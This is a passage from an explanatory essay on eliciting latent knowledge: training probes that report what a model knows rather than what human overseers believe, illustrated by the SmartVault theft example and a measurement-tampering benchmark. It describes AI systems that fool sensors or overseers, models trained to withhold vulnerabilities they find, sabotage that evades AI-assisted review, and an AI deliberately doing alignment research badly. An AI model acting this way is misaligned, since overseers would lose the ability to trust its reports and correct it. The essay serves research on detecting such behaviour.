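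Both remedies helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. On the political statements, only ensembles of principal components did not favour political leaning when the prompt asked for factual correctness. But one such ensemble, weighted by the easy questions, was relatively poor at ranking the maths solutions in the test with value judgements.

The easy questions are also limited, because they reduce a candidate's weight only if it gets some of them wrong. Labels for number comparisons can count against a probe that follows political leaning, since political leaning doesn't help decide whether 91 is larger than 19. But a probe that follows human opinion gets all of these comparisons right.

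## Can labels be made better than human judgement?

Training penalizes a probe for predicting human opinion only if the training set includes examples that fool people but have correct labels. The person who planned a theft from the SmartVault might be able to supply such labels, even though someone watching the camera couldn't. Labels could also come from extra sensors, events that come to light later, and programs that check proofs.

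### The person who planned the theft

Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to get such labels, turning to each new one because the previous one fails. In the first, a trusted person operates the SmartVault by hand, tries to fool people watching the footage, and then supplies the labels.

The operator knows more than an observer because the operator chose the actions to have a particular effect. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. If both think of weaknesses at random, the observer has a 3 percent chance of checking the one the operator exploited. A reporter that imitates this observer would therefore get about 97 of every 100 such thefts wrong in training.

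The counterexample is a reporter that still simulates human reasoning, but that of a tireless investigator who checks for all 100 weaknesses. It is wrong only when the predictor itself has missed the tampering, and the direct translator is then wrong too, so training on the operator's labels doesn't favour either reporter. Later, a more capable AI might corrupt the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no person knows. The direct translator would report the theft, but the simulated investigator would miss it.

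A linear probe can fail in a similar way. In the earlier toy case, the activations carried the model's own answer $\hat z$ and the observer's conclusion $\hat h$. Now add a feature of size $d$ for the investigator's conclusion $\hat k$:

$$a = \hat z\,u + c\,\hat h\,v + d\,\hat k\,r,$$

where $u$, $v$ and $r$ are perpendicular directions of length one. On the operator's thefts $\hat z = \hat k = -1$, while $\hat h = +1$. With such examples in the training set, a lightly regularised probe gives $v$ almost no weight. The labels still fit both $\hat z$ and $\hat k$, so the probe divides its weight between $u$ and $r$ in the ratio $1:d$. If $\alpha$ is the weight on $u$, the score for a theft that fools even the investigator is

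$$-\alpha + d^2\alpha = \alpha\,(d^2 - 1).$$

The probe outputs "present" if $d > 1$, just as it did for $c > 1$ when the labels came from an observer.

However, a linear probe can follow the investigator's conclusion only if the network already represents it, and representing the conclusion of someone who checks every weakness would do little to help a network predict footage. If $d$ is close to zero, the operator's labels are enough to make the probe follow the model's own answer.

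Experimenters already use labels of this kind, as Jayabahu did on the rival trials. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke (2026) trains models to look for software vulnerabilities and to withhold what they find when they think the overseer doesn't know the answer. The training also makes the models resist attempts to extract the answer, while keeping their ability to find it. Anyone who knows where the vulnerabilities are could use such models to test whether a probe recovers answers the overseer lacks.

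The operator's label is available as soon as the theft is over, but it covers only tampering that a person can devise. It can also be wrong if the plan fails without the operator noticing, for example because an accomplice never took the diamond.

### People with better information

The second proposal is to teach the operator more. AI assistants would help people form hypotheses, run experiments and follow arguments until they understood things like the transistor trick well enough to use them and label the results. To keep the assistants honest, developers would train them only on tasks that break into pieces small enough for a person to check. Several existing proposals, including debate and iterated amplification, take this approach. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that it works.

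Their counterexample is that teaching people what the predictor knows may take far more computation than training the predictor did. Training gave the predictor whatever knowledge improved its predictions, whether or not anyone could explain it, while people learn through steps they can follow. For instance, the AI system AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might take much more computation to train. Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds only a little to the computation needed to train the original AI. Within that limit, the assistants may leave gaps in what people understand. A reporter that reasons as well as the assisted people would then fit every label and miss any tampering that depends on those gaps.

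This is an objection to relying on assistance for every system, however capable. It matters less for a hospital with a few hundred software changes to label, which could pay for more review. A more immediate problem is that present assistance misses things. Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases* describes a test in which neither leading language models nor people working with them reliably caught sabotage in nine machine-learning projects. The people who planted the sabotage had better labels than the AI-assisted reviewers.

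People with assistants can label a plan before anyone carries it out, which helps when the plan is dangerous. Their labels can cover any question that people learn to understand. But a plan whose traces are hidden can mislead the assistants too, and a dishonest assistant could hide the traces on purpose.

For the third proposal, people would adopt whatever model of the world gives the best predictions. The method, called imitative generalisation, has three steps:

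1. Consider the changes people could make to their model of the world, such as a new rule about how transistors fail.
2. Train a system to work out what people would predict after making each change.
3. Search for the change that leads to the best predictions of the camera footage.

Once the search was over, people would use the improved model to operate the SmartVault and label the results. The hope is that a direct search finds as much as ordinary training does with the same amount of computation, which would remove the problem of extra computation. The counterexample is ontology mismatch. The model that predicts best may have no concept of a diamond, so people could use it to label only the footage. Christiano and colleagues regard this proposal as even more speculative than the second.

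"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" concludes that richer training data can't solve the problem in the worst case without something else that favours the direct translator. But data that fails in the worst case can still prevent many errors. Suppose a probe misses 100 thefts, and people could have devised 80 of them. If the operator's labels teach the probe to catch those 80, it misses only 20. That would be a large improvement if the system acts in ordinary ways, but a much smaller one if it searches widely for plans that look good, because the search could settle on the kinds of theft the probe still misses.

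### When the sensors disagree

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses several sensors, on the assumption that fooling all of them is harder than fooling one. This way, nobody has to know what happened in the difficult cases.

Each example has a text describing events, several yes/no measurements, and a correct answer that the method never sees for the difficult cases. The trusted examples are simple enough for people to rule out tampering, so their measurements are correct. The rest are untrusted. When all the measurements of an untrusted example are positive, it may be a "real positive", in which the desired outcome happened, or a "fake positive", in which tampering made every measurement positive. The task is to score real positives above fake ones, and performance is reported as AUROC.

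One of the four datasets is a version of the SmartVault written in Python. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond, and two pieces of code, a protector and a robber, then act on the list. Three measurements check how hard the hardest item is, how shiny the shiniest item is, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond, but the protector has already added a rock that is just as hard and replaced the functions that report the shine and the contents.

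| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Is the diamond still in the list? | Hardness, shine, printed contents | Best AUROC 0.93, well above simple baselines |
| Stories | Will the AI in the story really make its profit target? | Bank website, call to the bank, transaction records | Better than baselines, far from perfect |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Three features of a rewritten version | Better than baselines, well short of a probe trained on correct answers |
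| Functions | Is this piece of code correct? | Test cases | No better than the simplest baselines |

The functions dataset is closest to everyday work. For example, code that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

The most successful technique overall, "probing for evidence of tampering", works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a language model to predict each measurement, and also whether all of them will be positive.
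2. Freeze the model and save its activations for the trusted examples and for the untrusted examples whose measurements disagree.
3. Train a linear probe to tell these two groups apart.
4. Use the probe to score untrusted examples whose measurements are all positive.

The diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted training examples and 20,000 untrusted ones. In about 3,000 of the untrusted examples the measurements disagree, usually because something has fooled only some of the sensors. About 2,000 others are fake positives, and the probe never trains on these. The hope is that successful and failed tampering look similar inside the model.

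A probe could fit these training labels without detecting tampering at all. Let $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ be 1 for a positive measurement and 0 for a negative one, and let $A$ be 1 only if all three are positive. The score

$$m_1 + m_2 + m_3 - 4A - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

is above zero exactly when the sensors disagree. This probe gives every real and fake positive the same score, $-1.5$, so its AUROC is 0.5. It is the equivalent of a human simulator for someone who relies on the sensors. The model has learned to predict all these quantities, so its activations may well contain what such a probe needs. The actual probe nevertheless reached 0.93 on a model with only 350 million parameters.

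This is encouraging because the training labels were consistent with a reading based only on the sensors, and the test examples fooled every sensor. But it doesn't show that the probe tracks the diamond. Roger and colleagues excluded test cases in which the diamond was present but some sensor would have given a positive result without it, because detecting either the diamond or tampering would be enough to discourage an AI from tampering. A probe that recognises suspicious code could therefore do well. Replacing Python keywords and common words with random letters also barely changed the results, which hints that the models rely mostly on patterns that don't require understanding Python.

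Even on this dataset, it is unclear how much the techniques could still improve. Roger and colleagues write in one place that no technique comes close to a probe trained on the correct answers, and in another that the best ones almost match it. They do show that a user could set a sensible threshold without correct answers. They fitted two bell curves to the scores of the positive examples and chose a threshold meant to let through 5 percent of the fake ones. Their two best techniques let through 3.8 and 3.5 percent.

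The technique depends on failed tampering leaving distinctive evidence. In the functions dataset, an ordinary bug also makes some tests pass and others fail, so disagreement between tests is weak evidence of tampering. The text dataset has a similar problem. A capable AI might also learn to avoid half-successful tampering because people would notice it, which would leave few training examples. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could create such examples themselves, since fooling one sensor is easier than fooling all of them. Their datasets are fixed, so the results don't show how well the probe would work against an AI trying to evade it.

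*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* argues that detecting tampering is more likely to work than training strong models on weak labels in general, although a general solution would be more valuable. Measurements are usually available soon after an action, and they can cover any concrete outcome that several sensors can record. But the event being measured can corrupt them, so the technique looks for signs of tampering instead of trusting the measurements.

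### Later work on the benchmark

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that tries to find both readings of the labels. It trains several classifiers that fit the labelled examples but give different answers on some of the unlabelled ones. Suppose one classifier gives "present" a probability of 0.7 for an unlabelled scene and another gives it 0.4. The probability that the first answers "present" and the second "stolen" is then $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$, and the probability of the reverse is $0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$. The method picks the scenes where opposite answers are most likely and trains the classifiers to disagree on them more confidently. The user sets a minimum for how often the classifiers should disagree.

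Daniels and colleagues report competitive results on the tampering benchmark without using the untrusted measurements. Some of them work for a company, and they note that a patent on the method is pending. The method is useful when nobody knows which sensors to trust. But someone still has to work out which classifier follows the truth, and the suggested way is to collect a few correct labels for the new examples. In the SmartVault, these labels would have to cover thefts that nobody can detect from the footage.

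The classifiers could be useful even without those labels, because their disagreement is a warning. An owner could reject every plan on which they disagree, though that would mean losing some good plans. Unusual internal activity can also serve as a warning. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors for such activity on models with built-in errors, similar to the ones that answer differently for Alice and Bob. Some detectors worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

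### Waiting to see what happens

The simplest way to improve on the reviewers' judgement of a change to the hospital's drug-ordering software is to wait. A year later, the patients' records may show harm that the reviewers didn't expect.

Suppose the reviewers approve 1,000 changes as safe. Thirty of these harm patients, and the records reveal 24 of the 30. Those 24 changes are deceptive questions with correct labels, which most of the experiments on easy and hard questions lacked. They would count heavily against a probe that follows the reviewers. The other six changes are still labelled "safe", so a probe that predicts what the records will show would fit all 1,000 labels and miss those six. In the toy case, $\hat k$ now stands for the contents of the records instead of the investigator's conclusion.

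Researchers would have to save the network's activations when the reviewers make their judgement. If they used a later network that had information about the harm, informed people would already believe the correct answer, and the label would no longer separate the two readings. Chance also affects outcomes. Harm may occur even when a model correctly estimated the risk at 10 percent, but because such outcomes are unpredictable, they are no easier for a human simulator to fit than for a probe that reports the model's own estimate.

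Outcome labels have two large gaps. The hospital never learns what a rejected change would have done, so the labels cover only changes that looked acceptable. Nobody should carry out a potentially catastrophic action just to label it, either. Roger and colleagues suggest asking a model to predict the measurements before the action and checking those predictions for tampering, but they warn that the predictions could fail in rare cases, and those might be the dangerous ones.

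Even when an action is safe, its results may come too late to help people judge it. Roger and colleagues expect that people will usually need to judge an AI's actions within about a week. Many failures show up in that time, such as a power plant that isn't generating electricity. Other work gives no clear result for years. For example, if people can recognise good alignment research only once it has led to a complete solution, short-term outcomes won't expose an AI that is deliberately doing it badly.

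The event can also corrupt its own label. If a change to the drug-ordering software causes overdoses and also stops the software from logging them, labels based on the log will miss those overdoses. Blood tests from a laboratory whose records the software can't edit would be a better source. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a related problem in tests of AI systems, where a test may no longer measure what its designers intended if the model exploits a loophole in the task.

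### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, a program can supply labels that don't depend on what anyone believes. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof against fixed rules. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions, even if every mathematician expected it to be false.

Simple arithmetic can sometimes do the same. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that no fifth power is the sum of fewer than five positive fifth powers. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found that

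$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5,$$

which anyone with a calculator can confirm. A label like this could separate a probe that follows the model's own account from one that follows mathematicians' opinions. Euler's conjecture is no use for that now, because present models have probably read that it is false. Researchers would need surprising results that someone proved after the model's training data ended.

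A statement gets a label only when someone finds a proof, which may never happen, and a failed search doesn't show that the statement is false. The labelled statements will therefore tend to be the easier ones. The label is difficult to corrupt, but a bug in the checker or an unnoticed extra assumption, for example, could do it.

There is a larger gap between the theorem and the question people want to answer. A programmer might prove that the hospital's software never orders a dose above the listed maximum. If the list has the wrong maximum for one drug, the proof is still valid, but patients may be harmed. Harm also depends on nurses, pharmacists and the drugs themselves, which a proof covers only through its assumptions.

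Labels from mathematics might still help with other questions if a probe can transfer what it learns. Canavan and colleagues' probe for number comparisons is some evidence of this, since it also ranked malicious computer commands fairly well on the larger of two models. But people get number comparisons right, so this result doesn't show what would happen if the training set included proofs that had surprised them.

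The six label sources leave different errors, so a team could combine them. For example, it could train on thefts planned by an operator and keep later outcomes for testing.

| Source of labels | When the label arrives | Errors it removes | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who planned the tampering | At once | Tricks that fool an onlooker | Tricks that no person could devise |
| People helped by AI | After a review, possibly before the action | Tricks that people can understand with help | Tricks that the assistants miss or hide |
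| People with a better model of the world | After a long search | Mistakes due to missing knowledge | Questions the new model can't express |
| Several sensors | Soon after the action | Tampering that resembles failed attempts | Tampering that leaves no such traces |
| Later outcomes | Days to years later | Confident misjudgements that records expose | Unrecorded harm, and plans nobody carried out |
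| Machine-checked proofs | When someone finds a proof | Mistaken beliefs about formal statements | Wrong assumptions, and statements without a proof |

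## Can the labeller's errors be modelled and removed?

Every source of labels leaves some errors, and a probe can learn the ones that follow a pattern. Another approach is to keep the flawed labels and try to account for how people produced them. For example, if labellers mark "present" whenever the picture shows a diamond, we could treat their label as evidence about the picture instead of the room. Any method of this kind needs a way to tell which labels were wrong.

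### Labels alone can't separate truth from error

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies a similar problem with preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer what people want from what they do. This is difficult because people make systematic mistakes. A student who starts a paper two weeks too late and works through the night probably doesn't enjoy working through the night.

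Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour $\pi = p(R)$ and contains all the person's irrationality. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. Watching the person for longer doesn't help identify $R$, because the proof already assumes an observer who can predict everything the person does.

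Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Someone who competently pursues $R$ behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite, $-R$, and always chooses the worst way to get it. The second description is only slightly longer than the first. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they plan, which can't be inferred from behaviour.

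The same algebra applies to labels. Let $z_i$ be $+1$ if the diamond is present in scene $i$ and $-1$ if it is gone, and let $e_i$ be $+1$ if the labeller is right and $-1$ if wrong. The label is

$$y_i = e_i z_i.$$

Any assumption about the diamond fits every label if we set $e_i = y_i z_i$. Reversing all the $z_i$ and $e_i$ also leaves the labels unchanged, much as swapping true and false leaves the loss of contrast-consistent search unchanged.

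The parallel with preferences is weaker where facts leave evidence other than labels. We can open the vault and look, but we can't inspect a preference that way. The assumption we need, such as "people are right when nothing covers the lens", is also factual, so we can test it on a sample of scenes. That test rules out the interpretation in which every label is wrong. We still can't tell which labels are wrong when nobody can detect the theft, so the parallel holds for those cases.

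Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn people's errors from cases with known answers. They simulated agents in a small grid with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. They trained a neural network to learn how each agent planned on tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards on other tasks. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the losses from the network's inaccurate planning were far larger than the gains from learning the bias.

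Knowing how a labeller errs can be very useful. *Human irrationality* (2021) argues that irrational behaviour carries extra information about what someone wants, if the observer models the irrationality correctly. Similarly, if we know which scenes are foggy and that a labeller is always wrong about them, the labels for those scenes are as informative as correct ones.

### What the evaluator believed

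Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting people's feedback according to what they thought had happened. One of their examples is a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. It sometimes hovered in front of the ball instead, and evaluators watching a video thought it had succeeded. If we know they believed this, we can infer from their approval that they value grasping, not hovering.

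In Lang and Forré's model, an evaluator judges a case by adding up the values of its features. Let $\lambda$ be the list of features the case really has, $\varepsilon$ the list the evaluator believes it has, and $r$ the value the evaluator puts on each feature. The evaluator's rating is $\varepsilon \cdot r$, while the true value is $\lambda \cdot r$. Lang and Forré assume that we know $\lambda$, $\varepsilon$ and the ratings, and want to find $r$.

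They illustrate this with blocks of computer code. The table shows what the evaluator believes about five blocks. For the ratings, suppose the evaluator values the four features at −5, −3, 1 and 2.

| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −5 |
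| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Block 5 also has a vulnerability, but the evaluator missed it. Without block 1, the ratings contain no information about how the evaluator feels about vulnerabilities. Any value would fit, including a positive one, and an AI trained on a positive value would try to add vulnerabilities. With block 1, we can calculate the value. Block 5 gives validity a value of 2, so block 1 gives vulnerabilities a value of $-3 - 2 = -5$. The true value of block 5 is therefore $-5 + 2 = -3$, although the evaluator rated it 2.

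Lang and Forré prove that evaluators' errors can be modelled and removed whenever the real feature list of every possible case is a weighted sum of the feature lists that evaluators believed they saw. Evaluators can misread many cases, as long as the cases they rate are varied enough and they sometimes notice each kind of problem.

This recovers what people value, but a probe for latent knowledge should recover what happened. To correct the rating of block 5, we had to know that it contained a vulnerability. Evaluators can tell us what they believed, but when they have been fooled, the real features are what we are trying to find out.

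Lang and Forré suggest getting both lists from a capable language model's activations:

1. Have the model process each case as the evaluator would understand it, and save its activations.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the evaluator's feedback from them.
3. Apply the same probe to the activations from the model's ordinary processing of a case.

Lang and Forré have not tested this proposal, and they call simulating the evaluator its most speculative part. When evaluators only lack information, researchers could give the model just what the evaluators see. Otherwise, researchers could use an earlier, less capable version of the model, or a prompt such as "Think about the following input like a typical human evaluator". Lang and Forré doubt that such a prompt would necessarily change the model's internal representations. Sturgeon and colleagues' results give some reason for the same doubt,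 since training a model to answer in character barely changed how a truth probe scored the character's false beliefs.

Even a perfect simulation may not be enough. In the toy case from earlier sections, ordinary activations are $\hat z\,u + c\,\hat h\,v$, where $\hat z$ is the model's own answer and $\hat h$ is what people would conclude. Suppose that simulating the evaluator replaces $\hat z$ with $\hat h$. The activations for training are then

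$$\hat h\,(u + c\,v),$$

so people's labels fit both features, even when people are wrong. Their mistakes no longer reward the probe for copying them. But the labels still don't determine how much weight each feature gets, and gradient descent again produces a human simulator if $c > 1$. The method has reduced the problem of wrong labels to the problem with correct ones. It would solve that too if the model's ordinary activations contained no feature for human opinion.

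### Telling the model how good the oversight was

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* adds a description of the evaluator to each training example. After training, users describe an ideal evaluator instead, in the hope that the model will answer as that evaluator would want. The method requires knowing how good the oversight was for each group of examples, but not which individual labels are wrong.

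In one experiment on political questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote answers from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and Llama-3.1-8B trained on them with the viewpoint stated in the prompt. At test time, the prompt described an unbiased evaluator, which Llama had never seen in training. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model related to Sonnet, judged whether Llama's answers treated both sides equally.

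The other experiment used one-digit sums. A user proposed an answer, and Qwen2.5-7B had to decide whether it was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned $s$, a number between 0.5 and 1.5. The prompt gave $s$ as a "suggestibility level", which was between 33 and 100 percent in training and 0 percent at test time. The table gives the results in percent, averaged over five training runs for the political questions and nine for the sums.

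| Measure | No description | Random descriptions | Correct descriptions | Before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed political answers | 49.8 | 49.4 | 64.8 | 82.0 |
| Wrong sums accepted | 47.9 | 47.6 | 21.6 | 47.4 |
| Accuracy on sums | 51.5 | 48.4 | 73.8 | 52.6 |

Correct descriptions helped in both experiments and random ones didn't, so the benefit didn't come merely from adding text. But the political training still left Llama less even-handed than it was before. In three of the nine runs on the sums, the model kept its original tendency to agree with the user.

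The sums are also an easier test than they seem. Whenever $s$ is below 1, as it was in half the training prompts, rejecting a wrong answer earns more reward than accepting it. The model therefore had many examples in which honesty earned the most reward, and could identify them from $s$. For undetectable thefts, no group of training examples would reward the right answer.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* acknowledges that descriptions of evaluators will be imperfect, but argues that describing feedback accurately is easier than giving accurate feedback. This seems right, since a reviewer can truthfully report "I watched one camera for ten minutes" without knowing whether the diamond is there. A more serious objection, which the paper also discusses, is that the model may not respond to a hypothetical evaluator as described. If training covers one camera, five cameras and a visit to the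 vault, the model might treat "ideal oversight" as a very thorough investigation by people. Its answers would then resemble those of the tireless investigator from the previous section, who still misses tricks that no person understands.

Suppose the method is adapted to a linear probe by adding the quality of oversight as another input. At a given level of oversight, that input raises or lowers every score by the same amount, so it can't shift the probe from human opinion to the model's own answer. The probe would need different weights for each level of oversight, or the prompt would have to include the description of the oversight, which could change the activations.

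### Separating claims from facts

Scientist AI is a proposed system that predicts what is true and has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) connects the proposal to latent knowledge, arguing that we care less about whether someone would say X than about whether X is true. The latest account, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), builds this distinction into the training data.

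Most text enters the data as a record of who said what and when. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society made a claim about gravity in 2025, without asserting that the claim is true. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven results enter as plain facts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 as an example of a factual statement, while a forecast of global temperatures in 2035 would count as someone's claim.

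Suppose the data include "the reviewer wrote that the diamond is in the room". During training, the system must also treat "the diamond is in the room" as an unobserved variable that might explain why the reviewer wrote it. The system assigns this variable a probability based on how well it fits the rest of the data. People can later ask whether the diamond is in the room, rather than what a reviewer would write.

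In principle, this lets the system work out which claims are wrong. Suppose a reviewer writes "present" 90 percent of the time when the diamond is there and 30 percent of the time when it isn't, and both possibilities are equally likely at first. If three reviewers independently write "present", the probability that it is there is

$$\frac{0.9^3}{0.9^3 + 0.3^3} \approx 0.96.$$

If all three watched the same footage and always make the same mistakes, their reports together provide only as much evidence as one report, and the probability is $0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75$. A system that correctly represents why people agree won't treat a shared error as strong evidence.

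It is hard to ensure that the unobserved variable means what its words say. "A careful observer would think the diamond is in the room" could explain the reviewers' reports as well as "the diamond is in the room" does. Bengio and colleagues expect the factual meaning to be favoured because one fact can explain many different records, while an explanation based on opinions has to account for each context separately. For instance, if the thief later sells the diamond, the theft explains both the sale and the empty pedestal found afterwards. But if a theft leaves no trace in any record, the data give little reason to prefer the factual meaning.

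Bengio and colleagues present this as an assumption that researchers should test. They suggest asking about the same claim both as a fact and as something a person said, then checking whether the answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictory statements. They give requirements for sorting text into claims and facts, but no finished algorithm. They also acknowledge that the design only partly addresses latent knowledge, because the model might have beliefs that it can't express in words.

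Sorting can introduce its own errors. If the hospital's software has stopped recording overdoses, "the log contains no overdoses" is a correct measurement, but it doesn't show that there were no overdoses. A person or program has to distinguish these two claims before the data enter training.

### Removing known human errors

For a probe, a more direct approach is to find human opinion in the activations and remove it. Researchers could collect questions that people once got wrong but whose answers we now know, and train a second probe to predict the answers people gave. They would then remove that probe's direction from the activations and train the main probe on what is left.

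The choice of questions matters more than it might seem. If people were wrong on all of them, then $\hat z = -\hat h$, provided that the model knows the right answers. In the toy case, every activation is then $\hat h\,(c\,v - u)$, so the second probe learns the direction $c\,v - u$, which mixes opinion with truth. The only remaining direction in the plane of $u$ and $v$ is $c\,u + v$, and a probe along it has the score

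$$(c\,u + v)\cdot(\hat z\,u + c\,\hat h\,v) = c\,(\hat z + \hat h).$$

This probe measures agreement between the model and people. In the earlier example of 1,000 scenes, the 700 with the diamond in place would score $2c$, the 200 visible thefts would score $-2c$, and the 100 undetectable thefts would score 0. An owner who approved only the highest-scoring plans would reject every theft. However, the probe would also give 0 to scenes in which people wrongly thought the diamond was gone, so a score of 0 would indicate that the model and people disagreed, but not which was right.

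To isolate opinion, the second probe should train on equal numbers of questions that people got right and wrong. The model's answer then doesn't help predict people's answers, so the probe learns $v$. Removing $v$ leaves only $\hat z\,u$, and a probe trained on what remains will learn truth even from people's ordinary labels. But researchers need the right answers to choose these questions, so they could train on those answers directly, as Jayabahu did with the rival trials.

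Removal is therefore most useful when the known errors come from a different subject. Researchers might use past medical mistakes to find the direction for human opinion, then remove that direction from activations about the SmartVault. This works only if the model represents mistaken opinion in the same way for both subjects. There is limited reason for hope, because Von Klinski and colleagues used questions about the symbols of chemical elements to stop their probe from detecting obedience, and the probe also worked on very different material. But models may represent obedience more similarly across subjects than they represent mistaken opinion. Shah and colleagues also point out that people probably have different biases on different tasks.

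Removing an opinion feature also won't remove its proxies. If the main probe can still read "the picture shows a diamond", it can still be wrong about every convincing photograph of a diamond.

### Comparing rival probes

Researchers can train several probes that fit the labels equally well and look at the cases where they disagree. Daniels and colleagues did this with classifiers trained to disagree on unlabelled examples. In the toy case, a probe that uses only $u$ and one that uses only $v$ both fit every training label, and they differ on exactly the 100 undetectable thefts. People would have to check 100 scenes instead of 1,000.

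The footage can't settle these cases, so somebody would have to open the vault. That may be impractical to do every time, but a few visits could be enough to show which probe to trust.

Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so training it again from different random weights gives the same probe rather than a useful rival. Researchers could instead train rivals on different layers. Jayabahu's ally-trained probes, for example, followed the truth at one layer and failed at later ones.

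Without any penalty, there can be far too many rivals. Suppose a probe has 4,000 weights and 1,000 training examples. Let $x$ be the activation vector for a new scene, and $x_\perp$ the part of it at right angles to all the training activations. Changing the weights from $w$ to $w + t\,x_\perp$ leaves every training score the same but changes the new scene's score by

$$t\,\lVert x_\perp\rVert^2.$$

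Unless $x_\perp$ is zero, we can choose $t$ to give either answer, so some probes disagree about almost every new scene. (Lang and Forré's condition for recovering values has the same form, since it requires a new case to be a weighted sum of cases with feedback.) Researchers therefore have to limit the size of the weights or require the probes to pass other tests. If these limits are too loose, the probes still disagree about almost every new scene, and if they are too strict, only one probe remains.

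Agreement between rival probes can also be misleading. If none of them can read the model's own answer, they may all output "present" for the same theft, and nobody will open the vault to check.

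## Can the design of the probe favour what the model knows?

When the labels fit two probes equally well, something else has to decide between them. Researchers can add a penalty to the loss, called a regulariser, so that training minimises

$$L(g) + \lambda R(g),$$

where $L$ measures how well the probe $g$ fits the labels, $R$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ sets its strength. If two probes have the same $L$, the one with the smaller $R$ wins, however small $\lambda$ is. A suitable penalty would therefore break the assumption of indifference in the impossibility proof of Friedl and colleagues.

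Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would always be larger for the human simulator than for the direct translator. They tried five, assuming each time that the labels contain no errors, and found a counterexample to each.

### Penalising complexity

The direct translator seems simpler than the human simulator, because it only has to define each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world. If so, ordinary techniques such as weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, might be enough to favour the translator. Training a separate reporter for a single question should help further, because the translator would then need only a few definitions, but the simulator would still need most of its model of people.

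The counterexample is a very large predictor. The size of the human simulator depends only on how complicated people's picture of the world is, but the translator grows as the predictor's picture differs more from theirs. If the predictor tracks atoms or fields, even "how many people are in the room?" may need a long definition in those terms.

In the Game of Life, the translator has to store the pattern of cells for each object that people recognise, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator has to store the rules people use to predict those objects, which grow more slowly. Suppose there are five objects and people's rules take 10,000 bits. At 200 cells per object and one bit per cell, the translator needs about 1,000 bits, so a preference for shorter probes favours it. At 20,000 cells per object, the translator needs 100,000 bits, and the same preference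 favours the human simulator if people's rules have hardly grown.

The nearest equivalent in probing is to keep the probe linear or sparse, meaning that most of its weights are zero. The network has already computed whatever a linear probe reads, so the penalty applies to the size of the probe's weights rather than to the computation needed to model people. A small feature needs larger weights than a big one, which is why a penalty on squared weights favoured the opinion feature in the earlier toy case whenever $c$, the size of that feature relative to the model's own answer, was above 1.

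A sparsity penalty makes the probe favour the larger feature more strongly. Suppose the model's answer and the human conclusion each occupy one entry of the activation vector, with probe weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the second feature is $c$ times as large as the first. The labels fix only $\alpha + c\beta$, and a common sparsity penalty is $|\alpha| + |\beta|$. Raising the score by one unit adds 1 to the penalty through the first entry and $1/c$ through the second, so the probe with the smallest penalty puts all its weight on the larger feature. With $c = 1.2$, a probe trained with the squared penalty outputs "present" for an undetectable theft, but with a score only 18 percent as large as for a diamond that is really there. The sparse probe uses only the human conclusion, so it gives both scenes the same score.

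Experiments in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also suggest that the way to improve truth probes is to constrain them with more than one dataset "rather than to regularize harder". Probes trained only on TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite misconceptions, had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets together raised the score of a Mistral-7B probe by 42 percentage points on one of them and 33 on another. But more datasets can't separate truth from human opinion if the two agree in all of them.

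### Penalising computation

The human simulator has to work out what a person would infer from the whole video to answer even one question, whereas the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. Penalising the time a reporter takes might therefore favour the translator, especially as the predictor becomes more powerful and makes more inferences that the translator can reuse.

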